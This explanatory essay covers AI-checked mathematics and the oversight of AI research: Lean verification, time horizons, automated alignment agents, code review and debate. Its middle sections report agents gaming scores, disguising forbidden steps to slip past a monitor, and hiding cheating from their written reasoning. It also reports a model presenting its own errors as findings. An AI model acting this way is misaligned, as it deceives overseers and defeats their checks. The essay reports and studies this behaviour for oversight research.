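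*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well. As with Swanson's work on fish oil, some of the difficulty probably lay in combining results from different specialists.

### How Lean checks a proof

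Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can inspect. For example, a proof of "if a whole number is even, its square is even" is a rule that turns a proof that a number is even into a proof that its square is even. The rule can turn a proof that 6 is even into a proof that 36 is even. If someone applies it to a proof that 7 is prime, Lean rejects the step because the rule needs a proof that a number is even. Long proofs consist of many steps that Lean checks in this way.

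Proof authors rarely write out every step. They use short programs called tactics to fill in the details. A tactic or the AI system using it may have faults, but every finished proof is checked by the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component. People therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author.

Readers need to know what the proof assumes. An author could cheat by declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

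### The four tests

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they were written to deceive. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four tests for such proofs in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof had passed all four by 21 November.

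First, the formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean. Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers instead of only positive ones. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Alpöge did not have to write a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

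Second, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can take an unusual amount of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and produced the same exported file.

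Third, the code has to prove the statement that people have read. A program could redefine a symbol somewhere in 17 million lines, so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" is actually a trivial statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

Fourth, the proof must not exploit a fault in the kernel. AI models had recently become good at finding such faults, and Lean's developers had to repair several in 2026. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit one unless someone asked it to, but a proof this important needed independent checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results from several checkers written by different people. Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.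 Some older versions could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, but none found an error.

Separate checkers protect against a programming mistake in one of them, but they could all share a flaw in Lean's logic. Con-leche addresses this with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof about it, under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also helped to write the Riemann proof, so a sceptic might question con-leche's independence, but nanoda and another checker, lean4lean, were in use before con-leche existed and also accepted the Riemann proof.

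### What people still have to read

Someone has to read the formal statement, because a checker cannot verify that it captures what people meant. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all of the roughly twenty lines a reader must examine here. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The exception for 1 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis had no exception for 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

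A valid proof shows that the formal statement is true, but that statement could still be weaker than intended. If Mathlib's zeta function were never zero, for example, the hypothesis would be true only because there were no zeros to check. Mathlib rules out this mistake by proving that its function is zero at −2, −4 and so on. The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions deserve a closer reading because they came with the release and had not already been in Mathlib for years.

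Other theorems are much harder to state. A person reading the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, would need more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

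Readers can also misunderstand what a certificate covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Torres reports a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The certificate therefore does not show that the argument people would read is correct.

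### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition and a longer, more readable one. The table assumes ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Edition | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 47,222 hours, or over 23 working years |
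| Readable | 300,000 | 833 hours, or about 5 months |
| Compact | 76,000 | 211 hours, or about 5 weeks |

The proof's reading time fell by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Most of the original length therefore came from how Claude first wrote the proof, not from the theorem itself. An overseer who receives an argument too long to read should ask for a shorter one before concluding that people can't follow it.

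Shortening this proof was unusually safe because Rubinstein and Sutherland could run the short version through the same checkers as the original. The checkers would have caught any mistake Claude made in rewriting it, and the short proof passed. With a summary of a long report, the reader cannot tell whether it leaves out a sentence that mattered.

Ten seconds is enough to read a line of code, but far too little to work out why a difficult step is true. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest text is evidently not the clearest. Both editions also build on Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, and on ideas that take specialists years to learn. Not every proof can be shortened this much, because some short theorems have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s.

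### Attempts to explain the proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page draft explanation ready on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, aiming for the style of classical number theory. It covers only the original zeta function.

The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from three estimates. It proves two of them from published theorems. The third, which it calls the main inequality, is an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over powers of primes. The draft reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from these thirteen, but has to rely on the Lean code for the rest. Rubinstein describes the draft as a work in progress and lists what is missing.

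Others soon joined in. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that identifies the steps accepted without verification. For now, the proof is beyond human understanding. If these efforts succeed, it will turn out that only discovering it was beyond human reach.

### Earlier proofs by computer

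Since 1976, mathematicians have argued about proofs they could not check by hand. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, a result known as the four-colour theorem. They showed that any exception would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of these could occur in a smallest exception.

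Four other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, still too many to check comfortably by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that Coq, a program similar to Lean, could check from start to finish. That removed most of the doubt about the computer's work but did not make the theorem easier to grasp.

A more extreme case is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The question is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The numbers up to 7,825 have about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. The researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to cut the work to just under a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days. The proof took up 200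 terabytes, over 3,000 times as much as the exported file of the original Riemann proof.

People understand how the proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem works. It divides the problem into cases and eliminates them one by one. But it does not explain why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no reason beyond the cases themselves. The Riemann proof is more promising as an explanation because it relies on theories that mathematicians already know and find meaningful.

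### Whether people must understand a proof

In *After Math*, about the Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can share and build on. They think a genuine solution must be both, and they make the same argument about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They do not dispute that a Lean proof provides certainty.

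One of their reasons is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. That seems a weak objection to this proof, because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat Sutherland's checks, whereas very few people could check a long conventional proof in number theory. Anyone who repeats the checks would still have to trust the programmers who wrote the checkers, but readers of a conventional proof usually trust its referees.

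A rival proof also shows that arguments people can understand can be unreliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. An expert had studied it for months, and Vakil said it was looking good so far. About ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements, and that the argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

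De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta that the aim of mathematics is to answer "why?", which the Lean code does not do. McBurnett quotes Buzzard making the same complaint in The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Others accept the certificate and expect people to understand the proof later. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the proof will stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but that extracting its ideas will take years. Much of the theorem's value is available now. Yates points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which now hold. Axiom extended the method to other number systems within ten days, though its result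 still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean. So a proof that people do not understand can lead to new results, at least when AI systems do the work.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, and puts the Riemann proof last. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, he had already called for mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and improving proofs. He thinks the most valuable stage comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

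### Why few plans can have such a certificate

Lean can certify a plan only if someone can state its goal exactly, which is hard even for simple tasks. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the goal must include two conditions: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would qualify. Once both are stated, a computer can check a proof that the program sorts every possible list correctly.

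The builders of a dam might want it to supply power without ruining the valley. Nobody has an exact definition of "ruining", and the farmers and fishermen downstream might not agree on one. If the builders specified a limit on fish deaths, an agent might meet it with a plan that drives the fish away before the count begins. Lean would certify that the plan meets the limit, just as it would certify the program that returns an empty list.

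The plan also depends on facts about the world. A proof that the dam will hold has to assume a certain strength for the concrete and a certain size for the worst flood. If a larger flood comes, the proof is still valid, but the dam may fail. Even con-leche's guarantee has a limit of this kind, because its proof does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. De Moura warns that this software may have faults.

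Some parts of a plan can still have a certificate. The builders could ask for a proof that the dam's control program never orders all the floodgates open at once, since that requirement is exact and short enough for anyone to read. They would need another way to judge whether to build the dam.

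## Judging research plans and code that AI systems produce

AI companies now give AI systems much of the work of building their successors. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. An unnoticed mistake in this work could be unusually harmful because the flawed model may help build the next one.

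A model could also do bad work on purpose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The four included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about the models companies use now.

### How long a task AI can complete

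METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long an expert takes on each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. Such a curve can be written as

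p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and a *b* of 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

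The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Performance on companies' own work looks much weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that estimates of the 80% success horizon extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of the gap, but Naam also points out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark.

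Even so, the research seems to be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

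### Ten failures with a score

AI agents can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

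Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on three to five tests. A method that achieved 40% on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero, so the agents could not win by improving results on only the easiest test. The researchers also kept one test hidden, and the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on it.

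For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven because the people could not see a score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

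But people can benefit from the agents without running an even contest. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so a full run costs up to $960, excluding training hardware. That is less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been improving the model against the same audit, so the two scores may overstate how similar the models are outside it.

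### Choosing between proposals without a score

Much research has no score to improve, and somebody has to decide which ideas deserve months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make this choice, using 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The test includes only judgements they felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

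The best of several models scored 60% on 92 pairs. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several would is higher. So there is only weak evidence that any of them could judge proposals better than by guessing.

Suppose a system writes eight proposals and picks one through a three-round knockout contest. If each comparison is 60% accurate, the best proposal wins 22% of the time (0.6³). It wins 46% of the time at 77% accuracy, and 12.5% of the time if the choices are random. Chen and colleagues' agents benefited from making 150 attempts because a test identified the good ones. Without a test, the value of extra attempts depends on how well the good ones can be judged from the bad.

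The same difference affects how models learn. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take years to appear. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speed-up in programming and mathematics but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

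A weakness of *TASTE* is that nobody carried out the proposals. If a model correctly favored a proposal whose merit the experts had missed, its answer would be marked wrong, as was any move but AlphaZero's in the chess puzzles. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this by using later events. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know the source of each proposal rated the AI proposals below the human ones, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. A busy overseer may therefore overrate AI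 proposals, because presentation is quicker to judge than expected success.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two options changes many models' answers. It therefore asks each of its 502 questions in both orders and gives credit only if the model chooses correctly both times. Anyone who uses a model to rank research plans could easily do the same.

### Work that a colleague would send back

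The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the best models met 65% of the requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the full standard on any task. The test leaves out basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

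In the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily have missed the mistake and believed something false. Opening a few of the failed runs could have revealed the cause.

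In the November test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters because companies increasingly use models as reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that there was "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output. A second model can catch a crash or a wrong sum, but it may apply the same standards for good research as the first.

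### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested how complete this reasoning is. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had decided the answer.

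Those questions were short, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. On a long task, it relies more on its notes, so they are more likely to contain the plan. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, also from 2025. A monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

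In Chen and colleagues' study of research work in 2026, a monitor read the full records of 1,601 attempts, including the reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the test. One of these agents planned how to word its description so that the resemblance would look like coincidence, and a person who read only the description might well have believed it.

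The 2.4% is a minimum, since an agent that cheated without writing about it could have passed as honest. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If an agent admits to a trick in its reasoning, that is good evidence against its work, but reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence in the work's favour. An overseer also needs to look at the code and the results, and should not train a model to make its reasoning look better.

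### Too much to review

Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper, partly so that people could understand the method without rerunning it. Reading 1,601 papers at 15 minutes each would still take about 400 hours.

Bodkin and colleagues measured the strain on human reviewers in publicly available AI software. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Multiplying the two suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, for nearly three times as much code.

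People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, the same share as in 2024, so a company that counted only approvals would see no decline. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because some of the new code may be routine, or a machine may have already removed its errors. But Anthropic's staff also describe the problem. One said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

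### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Expert outside auditors would spend months inside an AI company following its research. They would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, partly at random and partly by looking for signs that nobody had examined it closely. They would study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

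The examination is for the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of the work AI did. They would spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer questions. At least one person must show thorough understanding of the design, code and process, while good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers do not know.

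A team that fails must stop developing that work, and the company must not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. A team with a less serious gap gets a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release systems and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be punished, and teams could appeal.

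A few audits can reveal a widespread problem. If teams do not understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece of work that the team does not understand. If the share is 5%, the chance is only 58%, so the auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

No company has tried these audits. Staff might cram for the meeting, though the short notice is meant to prevent this. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access might be reluctant to fail it, and a company might weaken the rules if a rival were ahead. Bodkin and colleagues' best answer to the last two problems is to make outside audits compulsory and not let companies choose their auditor.

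A team could also explain an experiment perfectly and still share the mistake in it. Because the rule requires only one person per topic, a team could pass even if nobody in it sees how the parts affect one another. The hidden-profile experiments showed that groups easily miss what only one member knows. The exemption for model behaviour is realistic, but it lets a team pass without knowing why its change made the model safer or more dangerous.

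### Checking decisions instead of every change

*Superintelligent Software Engineering*, which proposes that people review the decisions and contracts behind code, supports the idea with a simple model. Its main worry is that an agent will follow an outdated record, such as a decision that the team has since reversed. The number of changes that rest on outdated information and escape review is

E = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd)

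Here *r* is the number of changes, *k* is the number of records each one relies on, and *s* is the chance that a record is out of date. Reviewers read a share *ρ* of the changes and catch a share *d* of the bad ones they read. The table assumes that each change relies on five records and that reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the bad ones they read.

| Situation | Changes a day | Bad changes that escape |
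|---|---|---|
| People read everything, 5% of records outdated | 100 | 5 |
| People read a tenth, 5% outdated | 1,000 | 208 |
| People read a tenth, 1% outdated | 1,000 | 45 |
| Automatic check of every change catches 90%, 5% outdated | 1,000 | 23 |

These numbers are illustrative, and they count every change built on an outdated record as bad, although some would turn out fine. They still show that people who read at a fixed speed catch a shrinking share of the bad changes as agents speed up, and that keeping the records current or checking every change automatically can make up much of the loss.

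The proposal's own survey suggests that keeping records current is difficult. Of 452 popular software projects, 49% had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations did not exist. An automatic check cannot catch a change that agrees with an outdated record. The paper reports no measured benefit from the method. Its author also offers a tool for the method, in which the agent itself carries out the final review.

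Chen and colleagues' study included a small version of such a contract. Agents could not use test data, copy a stronger model's answers or generate data with a larger model, and a monitor checked every method's code against these rules before training began. In eight of the 39 cheating attempts, an agent disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor, but none of the eight produced one of the three best methods for the failure it was meant to fix. The rules were short enough for anyone to read, but the monitor that enforced them was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

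## Debate and other ways to check an answer one cannot work out

A monitor that is a copy of the model it checks may share that model's blind spots, and nothing rewards it for finding a fault. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method, called debate, that rewards one AI system for exposing another's mistakes. Two equally capable systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would use the verdicts to train both systems, so each would learn to argue in whatever way wins.

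The method depends on the claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting. They also expect debates to be short, because the systems follow one line of argument. If one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other prefers Bali, the first can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then only has to settle the last disputed point, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

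### One false count among 1,024 records

Suppose an AI system reads 1,024 of a company's records and reports that 312 of them show a violation of the law, when the true number is 311. At five minutes per record, a person would need about 85 hours to check the total, but a debate can settle it by having the person check just one record.

The system that made the claim, the proposer, has to give a count for each half of the records, for example 160 and 152. The judge confirms that these add up to 312. A second system, the critic, has also read the records and picks the half whose count it disputes. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. The table shows some of the rounds.

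| Round | Records in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 312 | 311 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 152 | 151 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 80 | 79 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | 42 | 41 |
| 9 | 683 and 684 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 684 | 1 | 0 |

If the counts for both halves were true, they would add up to 311, so a proposer that claims 312 must misstate the count for at least one half. The same holds each time a half with a false count is split, down to a single record. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 records to one, and the judge reads record 684 and finds no violation. If the proposer had said 311, all its counts could have been true, and the critic would have lost the debate whichever count it disputed.

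Doubling the number of records adds only one round, so about a million records need twenty. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that if an efficient debate can settle a question, the amount of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

All this assumes that the critic can find the false count. A critic that guessed would choose the half containing the false count about half the time in each round, and would reach record 684 in only one debate out of 1,024. Once the critic guessed wrong, the proposer could give true counts for the rest of the debate. The judge would then find that the last record matched the proposer's description, and would wrongly accept 312.

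### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this idea well beyond counting. It concerns two classes of problem from the theory of computation, where a procedure is fast if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast procedure can confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. For example, it may be very hard to find an exam timetable without clashes, but anyone can check one that works.

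PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every NP question and, most computer scientists believe, many more. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A list of good moves is not enough to prove that the player can, because a winning plan needs an answer to every possible reply.

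A debate supplies the replies one at a time. If *H* is the judge's rule and *q* the question, the proposer can win when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

This means that there is a first statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge says yes. According to the theorem, any PSPACE question has a fast judge and a debate of manageable length in which the best play on both sides leads to the right answer. A novice can similarly judge a Go move by watching two masters play on from it and counting the score.

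The theorem assumes that both systems find the best argument however much computing it takes, and that the judge applies the rule without error. No real system or person meets these conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The theorem shows that a weak judge does not by itself rule out good oversight.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for it.

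A standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest proposer claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into four ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both systems can establish that at least one of these four statements is false, but to find out which, the critic would have to factor the number, and no known method does that quickly. The judge could run the fast test here, but most long arguments have no such test.

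*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the critic estimate the probability that each part of an argument is true, instead of finding the flaw. The proposer then has to pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of four parts is false and neither system knows which, the critic can give each a 75% chance of being true. The part the proposer picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is 25 percentage points too low. If the proposer hides the flaw among four parts again, the error shrinks to about 6 points. The proposer's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw.

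Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the critic can do this with not much more computing than the proposer if each round has only a few parts. Each extra part multiplies the critic's computing by about eight.

An honest proposer needs a *stable* argument, one that small doubts about its parts cannot overturn. If each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*, where a small *ρ* means a stable argument. The claim that exactly 311 records show a violation has a *ρ* of 1,024, because an error in any one record overturns it. The weaker claim that at least 256 do has a *ρ* of about 5.6, because 56 of the 311 violations would have to be mistakes to overturn it.

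When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true, which is safer than accepting a false one. The main theorem in an early version of the theory contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

### How well people judge debates

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge instead of a human. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debating systems chose them.

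In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with the debates and 60% without help, while AI judges answered 76% and 48%. Much of the gain may have come from showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. Another 2024 study, from Google DeepMind, found smaller and less consistent gains when judges could read everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

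These studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a language model has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements before and after the debate.

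| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate clearly helped more than consultancy, but single judges did not end up reliably better than guessing between the two statements. Their figures fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and guessing would get about 46. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, so debate may mainly have weakened those beliefs. The vote is better evidence that people ended up knowing something. On related questions that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

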